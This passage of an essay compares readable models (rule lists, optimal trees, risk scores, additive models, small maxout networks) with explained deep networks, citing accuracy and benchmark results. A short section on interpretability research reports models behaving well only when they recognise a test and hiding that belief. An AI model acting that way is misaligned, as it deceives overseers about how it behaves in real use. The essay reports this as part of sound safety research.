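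Fleisher's reply does apply to tabular data when a developer is looking for errors. The pneumonia researchers could have exposed the asthma pattern by running each patient's record through the network with and without asthma, even if they understood nothing else about the network. Rudin concedes a similar point about the x-ray network that relied on the word "portable", writing that "even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. A person refused parole needs more, because a trend across many prisoners may not be the reason for the decision in that person's case.

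In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London offers a different defence, arguing that a model's tested accuracy and reliability matter more than whether doctors understand it. London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a convincing theory over careful trials.

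London's argument is persuasive when the test resembles how people will use the model. The pneumonia networks would have passed a test on hospital records despite the asthma pattern. Only a trial that sent some patients home based on the network's predictions could have revealed the danger, and the doctors had good reason not to run one. Lenders have a related problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The argument works on tabular data if developers can observe the results of following the model. If they can't, being able to read the model is a valuable second check.

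The last defence is that images and text need deep networks. Even a small black-and-white photograph has hundreds of pixels, too many for exact training of any two-layer network. Some researchers instead build explanations into deep networks. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe several families, including networks that compare an input with typical examples and networks that calculate how much each part of the input contributes. They warn that adding a component to calculate these contributions doesn't guarantee that the results are meaningful. The defence is strong for a hospital reading x-rays, which can't use a three-unit network, but it doesn't apply to a lender whose data has five columns of numbers.

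### Looking inside deep networks

LIME and SHAP explain a network by querying it with inputs and observing its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead study its internal values and weights. A complete account of these would answer Rudin's objection because it would describe the network's own computation. By the end of 2026, two of the leading teams had stopped pursuing a complete account as their main goal.

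Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". The researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate internal values into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The translation loses information, and they saw no sign that this error would go away. They had also expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Rudin's argument also applies here, because a sparse autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the first.

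Partial understanding was still useful. Google DeepMind gives the example of Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well whenever it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in its internal values associated with this recognition, then subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a rough idea of how the model worked, but they had a specific question and could measure the effect of their change.

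Anthropic has since developed ways to turn internal values into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal values in words and a second copy to reconstruct the values from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, a sensible precaution because an explanation can read well and still be wrong.

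Another Anthropic tool reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging slopes over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the internal values into groups, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. LIME has a related difficulty when it blends the formulas of neighbouring regions.

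In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team previously tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the outputs may miss warning signs. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and use tools that monitor a model's internal values directly. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real use, and investigators need to find out why.

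Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The Information called the work controversial in its headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,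 a largely favourable response, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, the hidden units of a very large network may be easier to name than those of a small one. He finds that when a network has fewer neurons, they cover broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. In a tabular network with three units and 20 features, each unit may have to combine all 20. The small network would still be much easier to follow as a whole, because naming a million neurons doesn't show how they combined to produce one decision.

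### A small network compared with an explained deep one

For a lender with tabular data, the two options compare as follows:

| | Small two-layer network | Deep network with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the published formula is the model | exact for one region or one change, approximate for the whole |
| Ease of use | one formula, possibly with dozens of numbers | a few short reasons, which may differ between methods |
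| Accuracy | often competitive on tables with meaningful features | similar on many tables, much better on images and text |
| What people can check | any input, and whole ranges of inputs by linear programming | individual inputs, and all of them only when there are few features |

Faithfulness is the small network's clearest advantage, but its users may not get the full benefit. A rule with 20 weights is exact but too long for most applicants, so a loan officer will probably mention only the two or three largest terms. Her summary is also a post-hoc explanation, and it omits the smaller terms.

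With a maxout rule, however, the lender can calculate how much it leaves out. Suppose every feature in the rule runs from 0 to 1, three features have weights of 5, 4 and 3, and the other 17 have weights between -0.1 and 0.1. Together, those 17 can change the sum by at most 1.7. If the three main terms and the constant add up to more than 1.7 for an applicant, the rule holds whatever the other values are, so the three reasons are sufficient. In a ReLU network, this calculation works only within one linear region. For a large deep network, such bounds are usually much harder to compute.

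The evidence on accuracy is incomplete. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, supports using simple models for tabular data in general. But it doesn't show that a network with two or three units is enough, and He and colleagues did not compare their networks with deep ones.

Fewer inputs also make mistakes in the data less likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. This benefit comes from using few features, however many hidden units the network has.

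A small network's advantage in being easy to check is smallest when there are few input features, which is also when exact training is easiest. With two features, a lender can run any network, even one with millions of weights, on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 inputs and plot its decisions. Apart from details finer than the grid, the plot shows which applicants the network accepts about as clearly as two written rules would. With ten features and 100 values for each, the grid would need 10²⁰ inputs, so a readable formula becomes much more valuable, but no exact algorithm can enumerate the candidate networks at that size. Premise 4 therefore supports small networks that developers train by approximate methods more than those they can train to a proven optimum.

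## Other interpretable models as alternatives

Three if–then rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137 questionnaire answers, at predicting which defendants in Broward County will face a new charge. A judge can apply the rules without arithmetic. A developer who wants a readable model therefore needs a reason other than readability to choose a neural network over a rule list, a decision tree, a scoring system or an additive model. Premise 5 assumes such a reason exists. The best candidate is that a small network can draw slanted boundaries, though how much this helps depends on the data.

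### Rule lists that pay for every rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found the rules with their CORELS algorithm:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
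4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Written as a formula, the combination of errors and length that CORELS minimises is:

R = share of training examples misclassified + λ · number of rules

In the comparison with COMPAS, λ was 0.005, so each rule had to prevent about 31 training errors.

The search builds lists from the top, and later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of the examples, so that R is 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5%, every list that begins with those two rules will have an R of at least 0.355, and the algorithm can discard them all. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS generally found an optimal list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. The proof covers only lists made from the conditions that the developers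 supply. Here they supplied about 122 conditions, each combining at most two yes–no features.

Across ten test sets, the lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. Angelino and colleagues also report that random forests, which combine many trees, were no more accurate than the lists. The lists hardly changed from one training set to the next, so they were less arbitrary than linear rules, whose weights can differ even when the rules are equally good. But the lists had much the same racial disparities as COMPAS, with more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. A short list does make the likely cause of such a disparity easier to find, in this case differences in age and criminal record.

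### Trees and scoring systems

A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the prediction. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, an algorithm that minimises the training loss plus a penalty λ for each leaf. GOSDT can also weight some errors more heavily than others, as the pneumonia doctors needed. On a classic test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares an optimal tree that has nine leaves with a tree from the older CART algorithm that has 16.

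Exact training takes far less computation for trees than for networks, partly because a test on one feature has few possible thresholds. With 704 examples and ten features, there are at most 7,030 thresholds, compared with about 8 × 10²¹ hyperplanes through ten of the examples. Also, once a tree's first test has divided the examples, the best subtree for one group doesn't depend on the other group, so an algorithm can solve each part once and reuse the result. A maxout neuron's hyperplanes can't be optimized separately like this, because the value of each one depends on which examples the others already catch.

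The number of features greatly affects how long an exact algorithm takes to train a decision tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested one on artificial data with 100,000 examples. Training trees up to four questions deep took only seconds with 50 yes–no features, but more than two hours with 300.

Most of these algorithms require yes–no features, so developers first turn each numeric feature into questions such as "is income above 2,000 euros?" The proof of optimality then covers only models that use the chosen thresholds. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which a common shortcut for choosing thresholds lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

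CHADS₂, a scoring system for the risk of stroke, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present RiskSLIM, which chooses them from data by minimising

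logistic loss + C₀ · number of non-zero weights

where every weight must be a small whole number, for example between −5 and 5. The total score converts directly into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which a network trained only to minimise errors doesn't provide.

With 20 features and a constant, that range allows about 7 × 10²¹ combinations of weights. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by using branch and bound, with lower bounds from linear approximations that never exceed the loss. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 examples and 20 features, it found a good risk score in nine minutes and the optimal one in just under four hours. Deep-ICE could not train even a single hyperplane on data of that size.

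The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What training minimises | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | share of errors + λ · rules | each rule |
| GOSDT | loss + λ · leaves | each leaf |
| RiskSLIM | logistic loss + C₀ · non-zero weights | each feature used |
| Deep-ICE | number of errors, with K fixed | nothing |

A developer could penalize hidden units in Deep-ICE by training with K = 1, 2 and 3 and comparing the results, but the weights inside each unit would still be unpenalized. The recidivism data had 13 yes–no features, so a rank-3 maxout neuron would have 42 weights and constants, compared with five conditions in the rule list.

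### How much optimality gains in trees

The best evidence that exact training improves a readable model comes from trees. On 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with trees from CART and tuned both. With the same limit on depth, the optimal trees were more accurate on held-out cases:

| Maximum depth | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 percentage points |
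| 4 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 5 | 1.7 percentage points |

Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees are better. Those that gave both methods the same depth limit usually favoured optimal trees, while those that let CART grow freely often did not. The comparison at equal size is the relevant one for a developer who cares about readability.

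The gap persisted with more data. On an electricity dataset with 10,000 training examples, an optimal tree with eight leaves was roughly as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. Optimal trees overfit no more than CART's when van der Linden and colleagues tuned their size, but untuned optimal trees did overfit when there were few examples. This supports He and Little's claim that exact training of simple models is safe, provided the developer checks that the model is simple enough for the data.

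Optimal trees also did best when they minimised errors directly. CART needs a substitute measure to choose its splits, but trees that optimised this measure exactly did significantly worse on held-out cases than trees that optimised accuracy. *Deep-ICE* makes a similar case for the 0–1 loss, with weaker evidence. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) also proves that, for a broad class of functions, exact trees learn at the best rate any method can guarantee.

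These results support premise 3 for trees and so weaken premise 5. A developer who finds them convincing has good reason to train an optimal tree, and exact algorithms for trees can handle far more features and examples than Deep-ICE can.

### One curve for each feature

An additive model has one function for each feature:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

A reader can plot each function as a curve, and the curves together are the whole model. The model that revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was of this kind, with some pairs of features added. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate neural network for each curve. Some of these networks have a single hidden layer with 1,024 units, but nobody has to read the units, because one curve shows everything the network does with its feature. As in the two-layer credit model, the readability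 comes from limiting each unit's inputs.

Agarwal and colleagues also plot a feature's curves from several trained versions of the model on the same graph. Where the curves separate, readers can see that the data don't determine the feature's effect, which they couldn't see from a single optimal network.

Their accuracy results show what additive models can lose:

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (higher is better) | House prices, error (lower is better) |
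|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.728 |
| CART tree | 0.768 | 0.720 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.562 |
| Boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.532 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.492 |

Boosted trees are long sequences of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model is almost as accurate as the opaque ones. The gap is wider for house prices, probably because the effect of latitude depends on longitude, and an additive model can only add a separate effect for each.

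Developers can add functions of two features to a neural additive model, and a reader can view each one as a coloured map, but 20 features form 190 pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reduces the computation by learning during training which features to use. Developers train neural additive models by gradient descent, so someone who chooses one gets a readable model without a proof that it is optimal.

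### Accuracy on tabular data

No readable model is best on every dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests nine methods for predicting a number on 137 datasets, and seven methods for two-class classification on 79. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and additive models made from boosted trees did best at predicting numbers. For classification there was no stable ranking, and measured properties of the datasets did not help predict which method would do best. A lender would therefore have to try several readable models on its own data. The seven classification methods include optimal trees, logistic regression and an additive network, but no ordinary two-layer network.

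*TabArena* (2025) compares a wider range of methods using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. The last column gives the average amount by which the best method on each dataset reduced the error of the method in that row:

| Method, tuned and combined | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
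| RealMLP (deep network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| TabM (deep network) | 1,552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

Opaque models have since increased their lead. Tabular foundation models are large networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without the usual training. On the 36 smallest of TabArena's 51 datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training examples, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,708 for one of these models, EXAONE-Tabular, and 1,349 for CatBoost. These ratings imply that EXAONE-Tabular should beat CatBoost in almost nine comparisons out of ten. *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods, rates the newer Kumo-Tabular above both EXAONE-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5.

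Rudin's view that readable models are usually just as accurate on tables with meaningful features therefore looks too optimistic as a general rule. It still holds for some important problems, such as predicting recidivism, where no model was much more accurate than three rules. The linear model is also the simplest readable option, and a good additive model may lose much less accuracy. A small two-layer network would have to recover a good part of the accuracy that a linear model loses to justify being harder to read.

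### When a slanted boundary helps

Suppose a bank wants to flag every applicant whose declared monthly income, x₁, exceeds the deposits in their account, x₂. A single linear rule, x₁ − x₂ > 0, does this exactly. An ordinary decision tree can test only one of the two numbers at each split, so it has to approximate the slanted boundary x₁ = x₂ with a staircase.

If both numbers range evenly from 0 to 10, a tree with n tests gets at least this share of applicants wrong:

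1 / (2(n + 1))

This is because each threshold cuts the slanted line at most once, so n tests cut it into at most n + 1 pieces. Each piece crosses a box in which the tree gives everyone the same answer, so the tree is wrong about at least half of the small square that has that piece as its diagonal. The minimum error is 25% with one test, 5% with nine tests and 1% with 49. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (He, 2025) gives a similar example with curved boundaries, where a plausible fit took 45 tests with CART and 48 with an optimal tree.

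A linear classifier could draw the bank's line too. But suppose the bank wants to flag anyone whose declared income and deposits differ by at least 1,000 euros in either direction:

| Applicant | x₁ | x₂ | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | no |
| B | 5 | 5 | no |
| C | 1 | 5 | yes |
| D | 5 | 1 | yes |

No additive model can do this, and neither can a linear model or a scoring system that uses these two features. The scores of A and B must both be negative, so their sum, f₁(1) + f₂(1) + f₁(5) + f₂(5) plus twice the constant, must be negative. The scores of C and D have the same sum, but it would have to be positive. A rank-2 maxout neuron needs only two rules, x₁ − x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ − 1 ≥ 0, and anyone at the bank could understand them.

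This is the best case for the network, but the bank could easily add a column for the difference between income and deposits, and a tree would then need only two tests. Experts often know which differences and ratios matter in their field. The network is more useful when nobody has thought of the right combination, because training can find it. However, Deep-ICE can search for combinations only among a few features, and with so few, a developer could also try many differences and ratios by hand.

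He also extends exact training to trees whose tests are slanted hyperplanes or curved surfaces. In the largest case, this raised test accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points over an optimal ordinary tree. Slanted and curved boundaries can therefore improve accuracy in models that aren't neural networks. With K slanted tests, the worst-case training time grows with N to the power DK + 1, as it does for Deep-ICE, with a further factor that depends on K.

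The opposite is true of boxes, which are easier to describe with a tree than with a network. Suppose a bank approves people aged 30 to 50 with incomes from 2 to 4. Four ReLU units can measure how far an applicant falls outside each of the four limits. Their sum is zero inside the box and positive outside it, so the network can make the same decisions as the tree. But the network's score rises gradually outside the box, while the tree's prediction jumps at the edge. To rise from 0 to 1 within a hundredth of a unit, a ReLU network needs a slope of 100, and a narrower step needs a steeper slope.

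Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, proves a general version of this for two-layer networks with unlimited hidden units. These networks can reproduce a box exactly if only the yes-or-no decision matters. But a score with a true jump is infinitely complex by a measure based on the size of the weights. This matters if doctors need a risk estimate that changes abruptly at some threshold. The proof doesn't cover slanted boundaries or networks with only three units, so it bears on premise 5 only indirectly.

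### Small networks with simple weights

A developer could also keep the network and make its weights simpler. In at least one case, an exact algorithm has already produced such a model. The recidivism list is itself a rank-3 maxout classifier, because all three of its rules predict a new charge and so work as conditions joined by "or". If each yes–no feature counts as 1 or 0, the rules are:

- 2 · (aged 18 to 20) + 2 · (male) − 3 ≥ 0
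- 2 · (aged 21 to 23) + 2 · (two or three priors) − 3 ≥ 0
- 2 · (more than three priors) − 1 ≥ 0

Each rule uses one or two features and small whole numbers. This list translates directly into a small network, so the two are the same model under different names. A rule list that mixed positive and negative predictions would not translate as directly.

Whole-number weights also allow a simple exact algorithm that tries every combination. Suppose a lender has 20 features with small values and wants a maxout classifier with two rules. Each rule may use at most two features, and every weight and constant must be a whole number from −5 to 5. There are 211,211 possible rules and about 22 billion pairs of rules, fewer than the 31 billion pairs of lines in the *Deep-ICE* search with only two features. The restrictions that make the classifier readable also make exact training possible with ten times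 as many features.

The same approach works for ReLU networks if the search also tries a plus or minus sign for each unit. It avoids the gap in the *Deep-ICE* proof because the whole-number weights specify how steep each unit is. The certificate covers only networks with such weights, so the search cannot find a boundary that needs weights in a ratio of seven to three.

Sign constraints, such as a rule that more missed payments never lower the risk, require a small change to Deep-ICE. The algorithm has to discard every hyperplane with a forbidden sign and also try hyperplanes that touch fewer than D examples and ignore some features. These extra hyperplanes are needed because, as a hyperplane slides towards the training examples, one of its weights may reach zero before it touches D of them. With two features and 704 examples, this adds only about 1,400 horizontal and vertical lines to the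 247,456 slanted ones.

Mixed-integer programming can combine all these restrictions, but experience with trees suggests it will be slow. According to *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026), integer-programming methods for trees are typically limited to fewer than a thousand examples and a depth of three.

None of the experiments described so far compares an exactly trained small network with these other models on both accuracy and how well people understand them. He and colleagues did not test readers, and Slack and colleagues tested only how well people could do the calculations. Researchers could test this directly by training an optimal maxout classifier, rule list, tree and scoring system on the same credit data and giving each one to different loan officers. They could then compare the models' errors on new applicants and see which officers noticed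 a dangerous pattern like the asthma rule.
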